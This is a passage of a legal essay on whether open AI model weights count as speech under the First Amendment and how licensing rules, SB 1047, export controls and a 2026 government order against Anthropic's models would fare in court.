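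*Securing the Weights*, a 2026 conference presentation by Trevino and Nikolich, takes the opposite view, calling weights "predominantly functional" and treating their release as conduct. In their view, the free speech interest lies in a model's outputs and belongs to the people who receive them.

### The rights of people who run the model

If outputs are what matter, restrictions on weights might still violate the rights of users. Rozenshtein concedes this, using a video game as an example. The government could not ban the sale of a game merely because the object code on the disc is not itself speech, since the ban would stop people from playing. CDT goes further and argues that users in effect read the weights with software and receive an immense range of expression, which makes weights "uniquely" expressive.

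Barthold cites two Supreme Court cases. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made people return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The decision rested on the recipient's rights. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court overturned a bookseller's conviction under a law that punished sellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The Court reasoned that sellers would stock fewer books under such a law, leaving the public with less to read. *Smith* is more useful to someone who publishes weights because it connects a burden on a supplier to the rights of readers.

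Both cases involved words that somebody had written. Atkinson and colleagues argue that a right to listen applies only to speech, and that nobody has a First Amendment right to a smoke alarm. Salib and colleagues think this goes too far. They agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government, and they classify general models as tools for expression, which receive some protection but less than speech itself.

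Rozenshtein also doubts that most users need the weights, since hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude without them. This argument is strong for people who only want to chat, but weaker for those who need control over the model. Chilson and Whitehair explain that the Abundance Institute built tools on Mixtral, an open-weight model, partly to avoid depending on companies whose policies it might oppose.

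Users can also lose access to hosted models. In June 2026 Anthropic temporarily shut down its Mythos and Fable models to comply with federal export controls. EFF objected that "code is still speech" and that free expression requires access to such tools, but conceded that AI models "raise new questions". Anthropic had not published the weights of those models, so EFF's argument about access concerns users. It would help a publisher of weights only if a hosted model was not an adequate substitute for the weights.

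### Release as a protest

A developer might also publish weights to make a point, for instance by defying a rule against publishing them. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would apply, because the release itself would carry a message. As with the draft card burning in *O'Brien*, the government would win if its rule passed intermediate scrutiny. Salib and colleagues give the analogy of a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which a state may enforce even against protesters who want to burn an effigy. A developer barred from releasing weights could still publish an essay against the rule.

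### Two releases under the Third Circuit's factors

Much therefore depends on who releases a model and why, the questions the Third Circuit now asks about code. Suppose a university team trains a small model to add two-digit numbers. The team publishes the weights, claims in an accompanying paper that one group of them handles the carried digit, and invites other researchers to check. Suppose a company also posts a large chat model for anyone to download. Krause's five factors would apply to the two releases roughly as follows.

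| Factor | Small research model | Large chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Numbers that are neither source code nor object code | The same, in far greater quantity |
| Use in context | Readers analyse the weights to test the paper's claim | Most people run the model to write, program or chat; a few researchers dissect it |
| Who communicates with whom | Researchers with other researchers | A company supplies a file, which users load into their computers |
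| Purpose | To give evidence for an explanation | Mainly to perform tasks |
| What the weights communicate | How this network adds | Perhaps the company's choices about data and values |

The university team has a good claim to coverage. Its readers use the weights much as Bernstein's colleagues used source code, to examine a method and look for mistakes. The team's paper makes claims about particular numbers in the weights, and readers need those numbers to judge the claims, just as they would need a table of results. This weakens the argument a state could make that the team communicates only through the paper and that the weights are just a specimen, like Kerr's padlock.

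The company's claim is much weaker, because most of its users want a working tool and learn nothing from the weights. Its best evidence would be the researchers who do study the weights, since research on how models work often relies on open ones. Krause's test depends on which use a regulation burdens, and a ban on posting the file would burden researchers and ordinary users together. Her opinion does not cover a single upload that serves both groups. For the research to count, a company would have to name the researchers in its complaint and explain what they learned from the weights, the kind of detail that Defense Distributed left out.

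## Which AI rules would survive a free-speech challenge

Suppose Congress required a licence from the Commerce Department before anyone could publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The department would have to refuse if tests showed that the model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. California's legislature and the Commerce Department have both used that figure to pick out the largest models. Engineers estimate training computation at about six operations per weight for each word, or piece of a word, in the training text. A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion such pieces, would need about

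6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

operations, a sixteenth of the threshold. Its developer could publish it freely.

### The licence under each test

Rozenshtein argues that the First Amendment generally does not cover model weights. If so, the government needs only a rational reason to regulate them, such as preventing biological attacks, and courts rarely strike down a law under that test. A company could still sue if officials denied it a licence to punish it for its politics.

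If the First Amendment covers weights, the government would ask for intermediate scrutiny, arguing that the threshold counts operations regardless of what a model expresses. *Corley*, which upheld the order against posting the DVD program, would support the government. So would a case Mark and Scher describe, in which an engineer charged with illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech and the trial judge let the indictment stand. A developer without a licence could still publish papers and training code and sell access to the model. If the government could prove the danger, the rule would probably pass.

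But the threshold only determines who must apply for a licence. The ground for refusing one is harder to call content-neutral, because refusal depends on tests of what the model writes. The program in *Corley* decrypted DVDs, whereas a chat model helps someone with a weapon by giving them information. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the government asked for intermediate scrutiny of a ban on "material support" for terrorist groups, arguing that the ban targeted conduct. The Supreme Court refused because the conduct consisted of communicating. Mark and Scher, who favour licensing, concede a "legitimate chance" that a court would treat mandatory safety tests as content-based. That would trigger strict scrutiny, which Paradis would apply to any law aimed at the distribution of language models.

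An AI rule could survive strict scrutiny. The *Holder* plaintiffs wanted to train two designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, and the Court upheld the ban anyway, accepting that such help could free resources for violence. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher reason that a dangerous open-weight model would likewise add to attackers' resources. *Holder* supports them less than they suggest, though, because the Court upheld a ban on support given in coordination with the groups, and a developer who posts weights publicly isn't coordinating with anyone. The Court declined to say that the government could forbid independent speech that happened to benefit the groups.

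The licence has a better chance because it is narrow. Officials could refuse only models that failed a test for one catastrophic danger. The Supreme Court said in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015) that a law need not be "perfectly tailored". A flat ban on publishing any model above the threshold would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny, because it would cover harmless models too.

A court that treated the licence as a prior restraint would also examine its procedure. Mark and Scher distinguish a "classic" prior restraint, which forbids publication outright, from an "administrative" one, which requires permission. To justify a classic restraint, the government must prove direct, immediate and irreparable harm. It met that standard once in 1979, when a trial judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the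 case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher doubt that speculative risks from AI would meet the standard.

A licensing scheme can survive on weaker proof if it has the right safeguards. The rule sketched above has no deadline and no provision for court review, so however serious the danger, it would fail for the same reason as the rule Bernstein challenged. Mark and Scher cite *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for rallies in parks, to argue that a content-neutral licence would need no such safeguards. They read too much into *Thomas*, which still required standards clear enough to guide officials and let a court check their decisions.

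### SB 1047

California came closest to enacting a safety law that would have restricted open release with SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Under the version that the state senate passed in May 2024, as Salib and colleagues describe it, a developer could certify that it had reasonably excluded the possibility that a model had certain extremely hazardous capabilities, such as enabling biological weapons that could cause mass casualties. Otherwise it had to take precautions to stop users from exploiting those capabilities. Later amendments replaced certification with a duty to take reasonable care.

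The precautions were the obstacle to open release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen prompts, close accounts and switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot do any of this to other people's copies. Salib and colleagues accept that a developer who could not certify a model as safe probably could not have released its weights.

Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry group, objected that the bill was a prior restraint. It was a less obvious one than the licence above, because under the senate's version developers would have certified their own models without waiting for an official to approve publication. But they would have faced penalties for getting it wrong, so a cautious company might have kept a safe model private. Courts worry about that kind of self-censorship, but many ordinary liability rules produce it too.

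Salib and colleagues reply that the bill regulated weights "because of what they do", and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions, even on source code. They apply this reasoning to a test in which experts try to get a model to design a new biological weapon. If the experts succeeded and the developer could not prevent such requests, the developer would have to shelve the model, and they think the First Amendment would allow this. They would object if California rejected every certification without reading it or set standards it knew nobody could meet.

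Salib and colleagues' argument works best for dangers such as a model breaking into a power company's network by itself. It is less convincing for weapon instructions, because the harm begins when somebody reads what the model wrote. As a fallback, they point out that courts allow restrictions on speech integral to crime and speech that materially assists foreign terrorists. But those exceptions usually involve somebody who means to help a criminal or works with a terrorist group.

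Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, so no court ruled on it. Newsom objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A court could have raised the same point when testing how well the bill fitted its purpose.

### Export rules and published weights

Federal export controls have so far not restricted open-weight models. Under section 734.7 of the export regulations, technology and software are not subject to the controls once they are "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting them on a public website counts as publishing.

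In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporting those weights would have required a licence, but published weights were exempt. The administration justified the exemption in the Federal Register by saying that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights currently outweighed the risks. Some commentators quote this passage but attribute the exemption to the First Amendment. The stated reason is a policy judgment, not a concession that weights are speech, and officials could reverse that judgment if they came to think the risks had grown.

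In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The general exclusion for published technology remained. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 Harvard Law Review blog essay, the exclusion reflects First Amendment values of free access to information. But the Commerce Department can amend its own regulations. When it took over encryption controls from the State Department in 1996, it did not apply the exclusion to encryption software, so Bernstein still needed a licence to post Snuffle online. If the department also removed model weights from the exclusion, a publisher could bring a lawsuit very similar to Bernstein's.

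### The order to Anthropic

The most forceful federal action so far targeted two closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). According to Anthropic, officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

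The legal basis was uncertain. Under the regulations, giving a foreign national in the United States access to controlled technology counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, and that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The department could answer that rivals can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the replies. But its rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it.

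Handing over the weights would probably be a release, so the department's authority is clearer over a company that sends its weights to one foreign customer than over a company that only answers the customer's prompts. That authority ends if the company posts the weights publicly. The essay suggests that the exclusion for published software might also have helped Anthropic, but that seems doubtful because Anthropic had never published either model's weights.

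The free-speech interests differ too. The order stopped people from using a service but didn't stop Anthropic from publishing anything, so the natural First Amendment claim belonged to users. Officials could also reverse the order, and did so eighteen days later, according to Miller (2026), *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. A government therefore has more reason to act before weights are published than before a service opens, but the rule against prior restraints is strictest before publication.

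One customer sued the US government. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes a Californian company that sells software to lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada, who lost access to the models they used. Among other claims, Legion argued that the models and their output were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from certain sanctions. The court never decided whether the order was lawful because Legion dropped the suit after access returned, as its law firm confirms in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

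Anthropic's lawsuits are about the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, not about publishing weights. In one, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim". In the other, a divided D.C. Circuit panel let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

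### A voluntary review

In June 2026 President Trump also ordered a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A truly voluntary review restrains nobody, but Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argues that the disclaimer means nothing if the government can suddenly impose severe restrictions on models released without clearance.

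A developer who held back weights under pressure from federal officials could cite *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) to argue that the pressure was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In that case, a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban books, but distributors stopped selling the listed ones. The Supreme Court rejected the commission's claim that it only gave advice and held that the system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The developer would need evidence of a threat, and a court would first have to find that the First Amendment covers weights.

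Such a developer would have trouble finding out what the officials expect. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the administration had not published the framework and that outsiders could not tell which models it covers.

### Would restricting open weights work?

Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government must prove that the harms it cites are real and that the law would reduce them "in a direct and material way". The Supreme Court required this proof in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), which concerned a law that made cable companies carry local television stations. The Court sent the case back for more evidence and upheld the law three years later.

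Evidence of misuse would help the government meet the first half of that test. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated destruction by AI. The government's case would be much stronger if investigators traced a serious attack to a downloaded model whose safeguards the attacker had removed by further training. An attack using a hosted model would be weaker evidence, because stopping the publication of weights would not have prevented it.

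It would be harder for the government to show that a licence would make anyone safer, because capable open-weight models already circulate and many of them come from China. An American licence cannot stop a Chinese company such as DeepSeek from publishing, and it cannot remove files already downloaded. If an attacker could get the same help from a foreign model, the licence would silence an American publisher without improving safety. The government dropped its case against *The Progressive* for a similar reason.

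Officials could reply that new models can do things older ones cannot. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that collected the 2024 comments on open weights, analysed open weights by their "marginal" risk, the danger they add to what already exists. A licence built on that idea would apply only to models more capable than anything already public, and its threshold would rise with each new foreign release. The January 2025 export rule did something similar by exempting closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. A fixed threshold such as 10²⁶ operations becomes harder to defend as freely available models improve.

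The government might instead restrict the foreign models. In July 2026, Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* described talk in Washington of banning the use of Chinese AI models in the United States. The closest precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and upheld a law requiring the Chinese-owned app to be sold or shut down in the United States. The Court relied on the risk that China would collect data on American users. That reasoning would fit a chatbot hosted in China, but someone who runs downloaded weights on their own computer need not send data to anyone.

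Technology companies published a letter supporting open weights that month. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, counted 77 signatories, including Nvidia's rival AMD and, after a late change, OpenAI and Google. The federal government does not appear to have banned open weights or required a licence for them since. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models.

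A challenger would also point to milder rules Congress could adopt, such as requiring developers to report how they trained and tested a model but leaving them free to publish it. A bipartisan House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have federal regulators set such requirements for training data. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that disclosure rules may also violate the First Amendment by compelling companies to speak. But courts often review compelled commercial disclosures more leniently than bans.

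### What a licence would need

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible because a system without them could be struck down as soon as a court rules that weights are speech, while the government loses little by following a fair procedure if a court decides they are not.

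Mark and Scher list four safeguards, which would change the licence imagined at the start of this section considerably.

The first requirement is a clear standard for approval. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed a civil rights leader's conviction for marching without a permit, because the city could refuse permits on grounds as vague as "morals or convenience". Refusing approval because a model gives "substantial help" with a biological weapon would be a clearer standard, but still a loose one. The law should specify the tests and the failing results, and let developers run the tests in advance. Mark and Scher suggest starting from the risk thresholds that OpenAI and Anthropic have written for themselves, though they call those thresholds incomplete.

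The second requirement is a prompt decision. Unlike the encryption rules, a weights licence would need a time limit that covers every stage. It would also need a rule for what happens if the time runs out. Automatic approval would protect the publisher, but it could allow the release of a dangerous model because an office was short of staff. Congress could avoid this by requiring the department to ask a judge for any extension.

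The third is court review, which the existing export system handles badly. The export control statute exempts licensing decisions from the law people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies, although courts can still hear constitutional claims. Officials would often want to rely on classified evidence, so Congress would have to ensure that a judge could see it quickly and that the developer could learn enough about it to respond.

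The last safeguard puts the burden of justifying a refusal on the government. Under *Freedman*, the censor must also start the court case, but judges might relax that requirement for AI companies. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned licences for sexually oriented businesses, three justices thought the city did not have to sue first, because an owner whose whole business depends on a licence has a strong incentive to go to court. A large AI company is in a similar position, but a university team publishing a single model may not have the money to sue.
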